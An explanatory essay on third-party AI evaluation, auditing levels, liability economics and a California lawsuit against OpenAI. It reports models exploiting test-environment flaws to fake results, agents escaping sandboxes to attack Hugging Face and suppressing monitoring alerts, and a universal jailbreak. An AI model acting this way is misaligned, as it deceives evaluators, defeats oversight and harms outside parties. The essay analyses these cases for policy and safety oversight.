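# Regulation, third-party AI evaluation and the shortage of expert testers

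## What is third-party AI evaluation, and who does it?

Third-party AI evaluation is the testing of an AI model, or of the company behind it, by an outside organisation. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be prevented from doing. Developers are the companies that train and release models, and frontier developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, train the most capable ones. Outside testers look mainly for dangers that could do serious harm if discovered only after release: help with making a biological or chemical weapon, skill at breaking into computer networks, deception of the people in charge, and safeguards that a determined user can get round.

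Developers mostly give these testers access by agreement and decide how much to show them, though a few laws passed in 2026 begin to require, license or reward outside testing. CNBC (2026) described evaluators as a quiet part of the industry until late that summer. Then OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where programmers share AI models, and Anthropic and OpenAI promised to bring independent testers inside their companies.

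Whether those testers can become a dependable check depends on what creates demand for them when a developer is free to refuse, where the domain experts come from, and what makes a firm test seriously when it would rather not find a failure. The hardest tests need the knowledge of experts such as virologists, chemists and specialists in network intrusion.

### One model, from training to release

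Training a large model produces a series of saved versions, called checkpoints. The developer picks one, adds safeguards, tests the result and releases it, usually with a "system card" that reports some of the test results. Outside testers have mostly joined near the end of this process. OpenAI says it has supported outside tests of early checkpoints since the launch of GPT-4. In a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), it reported that assessors of a later model, o3, had received early checkpoints as well as the final candidates for launch.

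GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model of mid-2026, is a good one to follow because the testers published their terms. According to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, a page listing the evaluator's work, Apollo tested Sol for sabotage, strategic deception and scheming (the covert pursuit of goals that the developer did not intend), and compared it with pre-release checkpoints. A second evaluator, Model Evaluation and Threat Research, known as METR, measured how long a software task Sol could complete on its own. METR (2026) lists what OpenAI supplied:

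- the final checkpoint, and a "railfree" version of the model;
- the raw chain of thought, which is the working text a model produces before its answer;
- a guide to setting up Codex, OpenAI's coding tool;
- updated answers to a questionnaire about OpenAI's main safety claims.

METR accessed the models through an API, a connection that lets a tester send queries to the developer's servers without having a copy of the model.

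METR attached a large warning to its estimate for Sol. It usually measures the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. Sol exploited flaws in the test environment more often than any public model METR had run on the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate was about 11.3 hours if METR counted runs with such exploits as failures, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. Excluding those runs gave an estimate of 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.

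METR considered none of these figures robust, but it still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's risk framework. It based this finding, the most consequential one, on the long-run trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI itself had shared.

An evaluator's contract matters as much as its tests because it can limit what the evaluator publishes. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its report. METR says there was an informal understanding that this review covered only confidential material, and that METR changed no conclusions because of it. But OpenAI could lawfully have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to mistake the evaluation for formal oversight.

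Testing can also continue after release. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) studied ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, before launch and then attacked the released version. CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws and combined them with a trick that hijacks the agent. The resulting attack worked about half the time.

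### What the testers can see

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of access. Some of its more than forty authors work for evaluators, including METR and Apollo, which would gain from the growth in auditing that the paper recommends. Its description of current practice is still useful, and it sorts access into four kinds.

Black-box access means sending inputs and reading outputs, as any customer does. Gray-box access adds a partial view of how the model works, such as its chain of thought or the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word. White-box access opens the whole model, including its weights, which are the numbers set during training. "Outside-the-box" access covers what surrounds the model: training data, source code, logs, company documents, and "helpful-only" versions without the usual safeguards. Testers want helpful-only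 versions to estimate the worst case, because a refusal from the public product doesn't show that the model lacks the dangerous knowledge. METR had gray-box access to Sol and a little outside-the-box access.

Brundage and colleagues found that, at the end of 2025, most evaluators had only the same access as ordinary users. Even testers with early access struggled with tight query limits and with developers who updated a model mid-test or swapped in a weaker version without notice.

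Evaluators also often have little time. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes how SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' abilities in biology, agreed to examine OpenAI's Astra model in five business days before release. SecureBio narrowed its plans to fit, then got only four days. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, told NPR that testers often get 10 to 14 days' notice.

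### Who counts as a third party

A developer's own staff do most of the testing. They have the best access and the most computing power, but their employer wants to release the product. A paid contractor offers an outside view, but the developer chooses the contractor and can choose not to hire it again. An independent body has its own funding and decides which questions to investigate.

People commonly call both the contractor and the independent body "third-party" because the term refers to who employs the testers, not who pays for the testing. In financial auditing, too, the audited company has long paid its auditor. Brundage and colleagues accept this arrangement for their less demanding audits and require outside funding only for the more demanding ones.

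Anthropic's first embedded evaluators, who work inside the company, come from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. CNBC reports that Anthropic pays for their work directly, although it thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. METR took no payment from OpenAI for its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, is one of four "independent" assessors that OpenAI signed up in November 2026, although the main audience for its findings will be OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) thought Goodfire's arrangement looked a lot like contract work, and it is hard to disagree based on the published description.

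To judge how independent an evaluation is, it helps to ask who pays for it, who sets the questions and who can stop publication. METR's work on Sol does well on funding but poorly on control over publication.

### Evaluations, red teaming and audits

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building one called Zero Energy, a simulated company network for a model to break into. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours, without human help, the first time the institute used the test. The network had no human defenders and the model ran without its usual safeguards, so the result shows the model's raw ability rather than what a member of the public could get the released product to do.

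For that, testers use red teaming, in which people or programs act as adversaries and try to make a system fail. When AISI's experts attacked the safeguards on an earlier model, GPT-5.5, they took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting past the safeguards. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) points out that AISI could not properly test the final configuration, so the public had only OpenAI's word for the fix.

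In an audit, an auditor checks a developer's claims or conduct against a stated standard and issues a signed report. The nearest existing example is METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR examined Anthropic's methods, test results, deployment information and descriptions of safeguards to assess whether they supported the company's conclusions. An audit can catch problems that model tests miss, such as a safeguard that works in the test but is switched off in one of the company's internal tools.

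"Stress testing" is the broader term for any resource-intensive search for serious failures, before or after release. It includes red teaming and evaluations of dangerous capabilities.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. The levels differ mainly in what the auditor still has to take on trust. The costs below are their rough estimates, and the dates for the two highest levels assume large investments starting soon after January 2026.

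| Level | Length | Typical access | Still taken on trust | Cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | API access to several versions, chain of thought, safety filters on or off, some documents | Most of what the company states | $300,000–600,000 | Now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Gray-box access, samples of training logs, safety documents, interviews across departments | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
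| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, authority to examine any decision, internal messages about safety | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, checks on the hardware, unannounced inspections | That nobody has a wholly new means of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

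The biggest change comes at AAL-3, where auditors start to plan for deliberate lies. At lower levels, they can find mistakes and sloppiness but would probably miss a deliberate lie. The paper links AAL-4 to arms control, where each side assumes that the other will cheat if it can.

The levels also widen in scope, from one system to the whole company. The paper describes the risk of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor is right about the system examined but wrong about the company. For example, a flagship product may be well guarded while the company internally runs a riskier model that the auditor hasn't examined. An AAL-1 audit rules out few such errors.

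Brundage and colleagues call AAL-1, the lowest level on the scale, the peak of current practice, and they count METR's review of the Anthropic sabotage report among the first assessments to reach it. They write that auditing as they fully define it does not yet exist. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 are a more recent example of the practice. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* names the four assessors as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will study OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Apollo is sending six people for four months, with access to unreleased models, checkpoints and training data. Apollo's assessment looks like AAL-2 in its length and the technical material provided.

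Assessors' access to employees looks weaker. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said in the same report that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

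Mowshowitz quotes Apollo as saying that it may not publish what it learns from OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so, which is a real protection. But an AAL-2 auditor is supposed to rely mainly on direct evidence, and under this rule what an employee says in an interview may reach outside readers only as a company statement.

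### The suppliers and their size

Few people do this work. Brundage and colleagues estimate that dedicated safety evaluation probably employs a few hundred people full-time. Andrew Freedman, who heads the policy nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide.

Nonprofits do much of the specialist testing, and each tends to focus on one area. METR is best known for measuring how much models can do unaided. Apollo Research, which Brundage and colleagues list as a nonprofit, concentrates on deception. Transluce focuses on the internal workings of models, and SecureBio on biology. METR began in 2022, when Beth Barnes left OpenAI partly because she thought a neutral body should develop such tests. It had 20 employees in March 2024, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, and CNBC found fewer than 50 full-time staff on its website in October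 2026.

METR's funding has grown faster than its staff. In August 2026 it announced commitments of around $71 million, raised over six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the commitments may be paid out over several years. Still, they suggest that funding is no longer METR's main constraint, and that finding qualified people may be.

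Commercial firms are also growing. Vals AI, which builds tests of how models perform on the tasks of particular industries, went from eight employees to roughly 30 during 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August, CNBC reports. Faculty is backed by the far larger Accenture, which CNBC groups with "accounting and auditing firms", though it is better described as a consultancy. Conventional auditors already do ordinary information security work for some leading developers, who commission SOC 2 reports in which accountants attest to a company's controls over data. Brundage and colleagues consider this kind of auditing mature, but they consider checks for dangers specific to AI, such as the theft of model weights, much less developed.

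Governments run their own testing institutes, chiefly AISI in Britain, established in 2023, and CAISI in the United States. Both test OpenAI's models under voluntary agreements, and Brundage and colleagues cite the institutes' pilots as examples of deeper access than most private evaluators have had. The institutes also have national security knowledge that a small nonprofit would struggle to assemble.

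All these suppliers have a fraction of the staff and computing power that developers have. Brundage and colleagues concede that the sector could not meet demand if every frontier developer asked for an audit at the highest levels tomorrow. They think it could probably cover most developers at the lower levels if it drew in people from neighbouring fields.

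## When does stress testing pay for the firm that does it?

A developer that stress tests a model pays for the testers, the computing time and any delay to the release. If the test finds a serious flaw, the developer also pays to repair it. Much of the benefit goes to others who paid nothing, such as a hospital whose network stays up. Economists use the term "externality" for harm that a firm causes but doesn't pay for, and they expect firms to spend too little on preventing it.

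California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, made a similar argument when he sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. In *The People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation*, he argues that governments, businesses and the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting themselves from AI companies' "unsafe experiments".

### A $5 million test

An example with invented numbers shows how large the gap can be. Suppose a test costs $5 million. One model in ten has a serious flaw, and the test finds it 80% of the time, so testing a model has an 8% chance of revealing one. Repairing the flaw costs $20 million. Leaving it in place costs the firm $50 million and outsiders $1 billion.

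Each repair therefore avoids $1,050 million of harm at a cost of $20 million, a net saving of $1,030 million. The test is worth 8% of that to society, or $82.4 million, far more than its $5 million cost. But the firm counts only its own losses. A repair saves it $50 million and costs $20 million, and 8% of the remaining $30 million is $2.4 million. The test would leave the firm $2.6 million worse off, so it declines.

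Legal liability, the duty to pay for harm to others, makes testing worth more to the firm. If the firm expects to pay a share *s* of the outside harm, the test is worth 0.08 × (30 + 1,000*s*) million dollars to it, which reaches $5 million when *s* is 3.25%. This expected share already allows for the chance that nobody traces the harm to the firm, or that the victims settle for less than they lost.

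The first test is worth buying for a firm that expects to pay at least 3.25% of outside harm, but a harder test requires a much larger share. Suppose the firm could spend another $5 million to raise the chance of finding the flaw from 80% to 90%. That would catch a serious flaw in one more model out of every hundred, which is worth an average of $10.3 million to society per model tested. A firm that expects to pay 10% of outside harm would value the improvement at only $1.3 million. It would buy the harder test only if it expected to pay at least 47%.

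| Share of outside harm the firm expects to pay | Firm's net gain from the first test | Firm's net gain from adding the harder test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | –$2.6m | –$4.7m |
| 3.25% | $0 | –$4.4m |
| 10% | $5.4m | –$3.7m |
| 47% | $35m | $0 |
| 100% (the same as society's gain) | $77.4m | $5.3m |

So modest liability can lead a firm to run the obvious tests but still give it no reason to pay for deeper ones. The deeper tests are more likely to require domain experts, such as a virologist or a specialist in network intrusion.

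### What already rewards testing

The result depends heavily on the assumption that a flaw costs the firm itself $50 million in lost customers, nervous investors, staff time and any new rules that an accident provokes. If that figure were $82.5 million, the firm would run the first test even without any liability, and another $32.5 million in lost business is not much for a large developer.

Developers test their models, and they give evaluators such as METR and Apollo access that they could refuse. They also respond to scandals. OpenAI called the July attack on Hugging Face a "warning shot" and said it was "investing significantly more" in stopping misbehaving models quickly, according to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Investors should also want developers to avoid a disaster because they have a lot of money to lose, although they want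 the next model soon too. The same article cites a report that put AI-related venture capital in California at $366 billion in 2026, with half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic.

Fear of regulation also gives firms a reason to stress test. CalMatters reports that, in the week of the lawsuit, a panel set up by California's governor recommended letting state officials order emergency shutdowns of AI systems they consider dangerous. A firm that prevents an accident makes such rules less likely. But the rules would also apply to its rivals, so a firm that causes an accident bears only part of the regulatory burden.

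Customers are probably a weaker check than they seem. A bank that buys a coding model has more reason to care whether the model damages the bank than whether an unreleased version broke into somebody else's servers. I expect reputation to work best for flaws that customers notice themselves and worst for rare disasters that harm strangers, which are mostly what dangerous-capability evaluations are about.

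### The penalty for knowing

Tests of AI models find some flaws that the firm can repair and others that nobody knows how to fix. A record of an unfixable flaw can hurt the firm later. If the flaw leads the model to harm someone, the victim's lawyers can use it to show that the firm knew about the problem and carried on. In California and many other states, a jury can then add punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant who consciously disregarded a danger.

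Suppose that the $5 million test also has a 30% chance of recording a flaw that the firm can't repair, and that such a record raises the firm's expected liability by *K*. For a firm that expects to pay 10% of outside harm, the gain from testing falls from $5.4 million to $5.4 million minus 0.3*K*, so the firm tests only if *K* is below $18 million.

Society's gain from the test is still $77.4 million, because *K* only moves money from the firm to other people. The true gain may be higher, because if the firm finds a flaw it can't repair, it could still delay the release, restrict who can use the model, or warn the people at risk.

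Raising liability can make a firm less willing to test if it also raises *K*. Every extra dollar the firm expects to pay for an unrepaired flaw adds 8 cents to the value of the test. But the firm has a 30% chance of incurring *K*, so if the same change raises *K* by 27 cents, the expected cost of testing rises by just over 8 cents, which cancels the benefit. If *K* rises by more than that, the firm becomes less willing to test. The size of the damages therefore matters less than how much more a firm pays if it knew about the danger.

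Plaintiffs in recent lawsuits against OpenAI use what the company knew. Florida alleges that OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, disregarded repeated warnings from experts inside and outside the company (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier files first nation state led lawsuit against OpenAI*). British Columbia has sued over a school shooting, alleging that OpenAI failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT (AFP, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public*, 2026). A company that never looked for such activity would have less to report.

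But officials also blame firms for failing to check. The Iowa Attorney General's Office's *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) faults OpenAI for having "failed to confirm" that its supposedly isolated testing environment was isolated. If courts agree that a firm must pay for what it should have checked, not checking also becomes expensive, and *K* shrinks.

### Strict liability and negligence

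Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, studied this problem in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992) by comparing two legal rules that treat a firm's knowledge differently.

Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Shavell showed that this gives the firm the right incentive to investigate. Because the firm bears the full cost of the harm, the test in the example is worth $82.4 million to the firm as well as to society. Leaving punitive damages aside, the firm also pays the same amount whether or not it knew about the flaw.

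Under negligence, a firm pays only if it took less than reasonable care, so the outcome depends on what the court counts as care. Suppose the court asks only whether the firm behaved reasonably given what it knew. A firm that skipped the test did not know about the flaw, so it owes outsiders nothing. The test is then worth $2.4 million to the firm, which again declines it.

The firm's choice changes if the court also asks whether a reasonable firm would have tested. A reasonable firm would have, since $5 million buys $82.4 million of benefit. A firm that skips the test now faces a 10% chance of losing $1,050 million, an expected loss of $105 million. A firm that runs the test and repairs what it finds expects costs of $7.6 million: $5 million for the test, $1.6 million for repairs and $1 million for its own losses from flaws the test misses. It owes outsiders nothing for those missed flaws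 because it took reasonable care. Negligence can therefore work as well as strict liability, provided that courts judge the decision not to test.

This would be difficult for a court, because the judge or jury would need to know which tests were available, what they cost and what they would probably have found, even though nobody ran them. METR did test GPT-5.6 Sol, and it still wouldn't vouch for its own estimates of how long a task the model could complete.

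Plaintiffs often plead strict liability and negligence together. In Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI* (2026), a private lawsuit in San Francisco, the plaintiff claims both for defective design and for failure to warn. Knowledge still matters to the strict liability claim for failure to warn, because California holds a manufacturer strictly liable only for not warning of risks that it knew about or that science at the time could have revealed.

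Product liability also covers only products, and some of the worst AI accidents may happen before a model becomes one. The attack on Hugging Face came mainly from an internal research model that OpenAI hadn't released. Bonta's two claims in the California case are instead for public nuisance, which covers harm to a community, and unfair competition, which covers unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices.

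### Why a duty to disclose can reduce testing

Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite explained in *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (1985) how a law that makes firms publish every result, to stop them hiding bad ones, can lead to less testing.

Suppose a seller can choose whether to test a product and whether to publish the result. Buyers can't tell whether it has tested, and it can't prove that it hasn't. If it says nothing, buyers suspect a bad result and offer less. The seller therefore does best to test and to publish the result if it is good. Sellers with middling results then publish too, so that buyers don't mistake them for the worst, and most of the information comes out.

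Now suppose that the law requires the seller to publish any result it has. If a law-abiding seller publishes nothing, buyers can infer that it never tested, so they treat the product as average. A seller who is content with an average price may then choose not to test, even if the test is free, to avoid the risk of a bad result.

*Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2012) analyzes firms that pay to learn about the dangers of their products. For any given amount of information, mandatory disclosure is better because consumers can use what the firm knows. But firms gather more information when disclosure is voluntary because they can keep quiet about bad news, so either rule may be better overall. This holds both when firms face no liability and when they are liable for negligence. Under strict liability, the two rules have the same effect because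 the firm pays for the harm anyway and gains nothing from hiding the risk.

Both papers are about products that might hurt their buyers, but in the worked example nearly all the harm falls on people who buy nothing from the firm. Buyers then have less reason to punish a seller that discloses nothing, which weakens the market pressure that makes voluntary disclosure work in Matthews and Postlewaite's model. Voluntary disclosure is therefore less attractive for frontier AI than the theory suggests, but a disclosure rule could still discourage testing.

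In both models, disclosure rules reduce testing because the firm is free not to test. If the law requires the firm to test, the information exists in any case, and a disclosure rule no longer discourages testing. The audit mandates now appearing in some laws could work this way.

A firm that is required to test can still choose how thorough the test is. Suppose *K* is $30 million and the firm expects to pay 10% of outside harm. The good test leaves it $3.6 million worse off, so it wouldn't run that test voluntarily. If the law requires "a test", the firm can pick one that costs $1 million, catches a serious flaw only 10% of the time and has a 3% chance of recording a problem that can't be fixed. This test satisfies the law and leaves the firm only $0.6 million worse off. Society gains $9.3 million from it, compared with $77.4 million from the good test.

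The usefulness of a duty to test therefore depends on how the law defines a test. A law could set minimum time, access and expertise, or it could let someone other than the developer decide whether the testing was good enough. SecureBio's four days with Astra would count as outside testing under a law that did neither.

### When the damages exceed the firm's assets

Strict liability gives the right incentives only if the firm can pay for the harm it causes. A firm can't lose more than it has, so harm beyond that amount doesn't affect its decisions. Shavell's 1986 paper *The Judgment Proof Problem* describes this difficulty.

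If firms in the worked example were strictly liable for all outside harm, any unrepaired flaw would bankrupt a firm worth less than $1,050 million. A firm worth less than about $81 million would still refuse the $5 million test. Without the test, it would have a 10% chance of losing everything, but it has too little to lose for the test to be worth buying. A small company that fine-tunes a powerful open model (one whose weights anyone can download) could easily be in this position.

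The largest developers could pay for a $1 billion accident but not for a pandemic. Liability therefore gives them a reason to make such a catastrophe less likely, but little reason to make it smaller. Suppose that a developer is worth $500 billion and a catastrophe would do $5,000 billion of harm. Even under perfect strict liability, the developer would pay for only 10% of the harm. It would still have a strong reason to buy a $5 million test that could help prevent the catastrophe. But it would gain nothing from a safeguard that reduced the harm to $1,000 billion, because it would be bankrupt in either case.

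Governments can require firms to carry insurance, which gives an insurer with more money than the firm a reason to ask about testing before it sets a price. They can also require testing in advance instead of waiting to award damages. Requiring testing has a clear advantage for disasters too large for any insurer to cover.

### Incident reports

A duty to report accidents is a kind of disclosure rule, so it raises the same problem. A firm can report only the accidents it detects, so if each report brings investigators and lawsuits, the firm has some incentive to monitor poorly.

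California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and the governor's panel wants to shorten this to 48 hours, according to CalMatters. A shorter deadline would help other companies protect themselves sooner and give the developer less time to polish its account. First reports would also often be wrong, which is tolerable if the developer can correct its mistakes without having them count against it. Otherwise, those mistakes would be another source of *K*.

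A developer's incentive not to look for an incident depends on who else could discover it. Hugging Face disclosed the July intrusion on 16 July, five days before OpenAI announced its agents' role. OpenAI couldn't have kept an attack on another company secret for long, so a duty to report such attacks gives it little extra reason to avoid detecting them. Incidents inside a developer's own network are harder for outsiders to discover. California alleges that OpenAI's agents also compromised OpenAI's own internal infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems, which perhaps nobody would have discovered without good monitoring.

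The theory therefore suggests pairing a reporting duty with a duty to monitor and test. The panel recommended roughly this combination, with mandatory tests by independent auditors and wider, faster reporting. Adopting only the reporting recommendations would be cheaper, but would give developers another reason to keep poor records.

### Legal privilege over test reports

Companies can also try to keep their test reports out of court. In the United States, attorney–client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and its lawyer about legal advice. The work-product doctrine protects material a lawyer's team prepares because it expects a lawsuit. A developer can therefore have its lawyers hire the testers and then argue that the report is part of its legal defence.

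Having lawyers commission a report doesn't always keep it confidential. After a data breach in 2019, the bank Capital One had its lawyers commission a report from the security firm Mandiant. A federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to give the report to customers who were suing it, partly because the bank would have wanted a similar report for business reasons anyway. Legal privilege also protects communications, not facts, so a plaintiff can still ask how many times a developer lost control of its agents, even if the report containing the count stays confidential.

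Where privilege does work, it reduces *K*, which makes testing more attractive. In the example, a firm that expects to pay 10% of outside harm and has a *K* of zero gains $5.4 million from the test. But Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods, who studied investigations of computer breaches in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), found that lawyers trying to preserve privilege often restrict who sees the findings, and sometimes tell investigators to leave out recommendations or not to write a report at all.

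Testing can lose much of its value if the engineers who could fix the flaws don't hear about them. If they hear about only half the flaws that the test finds, the firm's gain falls from $5.4 million to $0.2 million. Other developers, whose systems may have the same flaws, learn nothing from the test.

Attorney–client privilege also gives a developer worried about lawsuits good reason to keep its most revealing tests in-house, under its lawyers' direction, rather than use an independent evaluator. A company that shares a privileged document with an outsider usually loses the protection, and a report that an evaluator publishes is not privileged. Some lawmakers have proposed legal protection for firms that pass an outside check, which would give developers a reason to use independent evaluators.

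### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

The California case shows how a government lawyer uses a developer's own records. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

While OpenAI was testing its agents' cyberattack skills with ExploitGym, they escaped their sandbox, a supposedly isolated environment, and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. Bonta calls this "entirely foreseeable". He alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment with reduced safeguards, and failed to follow its own internal policies.

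OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the California Attorney General's Office. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents when the state sued, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports. The larger figure counts cases that OpenAI itself identified, not successful cyberattacks, and some may have been minor. OpenAI has said it found no other incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face.

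Polinsky and Shavell would expect a gap like the one between 27 and 80 when disclosure is voluntary, although OpenAI may have had other reasons for leaving cases out. OpenAI knew the larger number only because it kept track, so a developer with worse monitoring would have had a smaller number to disclose.

Bonta also uses two of OpenAI's own findings in the state's case, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). In October, the company reported that agents working inside it had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. The second finding resembles the unrepairable flaw in the worked example. Other developers would benefit from knowing about it, nobody has a simple fix, and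 publishing it gave the state more evidence.

Good detection can also count against a firm in court, because it sets a time from which any delay in responding can be measured. On 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, an agent allegedly escaped its sandbox during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. According to IBTimes UK, the state claims that OpenAI detected this within minutes, but that the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in.

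Still, the case would not punish OpenAI only for keeping records. Bonta alleges that the company "ignored or missed" signs of earlier escapes, so he would blame it whether or not it saw them. He also faults it for revealing too little, alleging that it answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) reports that OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed Bonta's office several times.

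The company's public promises matter at least as much as its records. Much of the unfair competition claim depends on the difference between what OpenAI said about its safeguards and what it allegedly did. An internal report of a failed safeguard is awkward on its own, but it becomes evidence of deception if the company had told the public that the safeguard worked. A developer can reduce this part of *K* by making modest claims about its safeguards and correcting them when a test shows a safeguard failing.

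The financial penalties could be small. The state wants $2,500 from each of the two named defendants for every violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the total would be $400,000, about the price of the most limited kind of audit that Brundage and colleagues describe. The total would be far higher if the court counted each misled customer as a separate violation. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and a court order to change how the company works.

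Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that a judge could order safeguards, including better monitoring of AI agents. Such an order would come close to giving OpenAI a duty to test. Ho also thought that discovery, when each side must hand over relevant evidence, could produce a fuller account of what happened. A settlement before trial might keep much of that account from becoming public.

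Fifteen other states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the Hugging Face attack. A company can't lawfully destroy evidence after such a demand, so the only safe way to avoid holding damaging records is never to make them. This is why the treatment of OpenAI's disclosures matters to other developers. According to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), OpenAI says that it published a detailed technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, and notified the organisations affected. If the court gives OpenAI credit for this when choosing a remedy, candour will carry less legal risk for all developers. If the admissions only increase the penalty, lawyers at other companies will advise their clients to write less down.

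The case also shows that testing itself can do harm, which the worked example leaves out. The agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and California argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. On the invented numbers, the $5 million test would stop being worthwhile to society if it had more than about a 7.7% chance of causing a $1,000 million accident. The firm would ignore most of that risk for the same reason that it ignores most of the harm from an unrepaired flaw. A law that required more stress testing without secure test environments could therefore increase the danger it was meant to reduce.

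## What outside testing do laws require?

As of December 2026, no American law requires frontier developers to let outsiders test their models for dangerous abilities. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, but the auditor will check whether the developer followed its own safety plan rather than test its models. California will approve auditors but won't require anyone to hire them. The European Union comes closest to requiring outside tests of the models themselves, although a developer that looks for a qualified evaluator and can't find one may go ahead without one.

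### Illinois: a check on the developer's own plan

New York City already requires audits of hiring software, and the EU requires audits of large online platforms. Illinois is the first state to require them of frontier AI developers. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits start a year later. California and New York had already passed laws on frontier AI, but neither law requires audits, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

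The duty applies to "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Operations used for later fine-tuning count towards the total. A start-up with a huge model and little revenue therefore does not need an audit, nor does a rich company that only uses other firms' models.

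From 1 January 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each of these developers to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or evading the control of its developer or user.

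The plan must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including how it decides that a model has become dangerous, what safeguards it then adds, how it protects the model's weights, and how it uses third parties to assess the risks. The developer chooses its own approach to each. The Act does not set a danger threshold, specify any tests or guarantee testers a minimum amount of time.

The developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance. The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls, including whether it has put senior staff with enough authority in charge of them. The audit also covers the risk summaries that the developer must publish when it releases a model, and the summaries of risks from internal use of its models that it must send the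 state, normally every three months.

Suppose one developer promises outside biologists 20 business days with every new model, then gives them four. The auditor would probably have to record a material deviation, and the state could fine the developer for breaking its own plan. A second developer that promises to consult outside biologists "where appropriate" and consults none might well pass its audit. The first developer did more testing but got the worse audit, so a cautious company lawyer would recommend a modest plan.

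Publicity limits this somewhat. Customers, journalists and rival companies can read and compare the plans, and a developer that materially changes its plan must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company that already uses outside testers would also find it awkward to leave them out of its plan.

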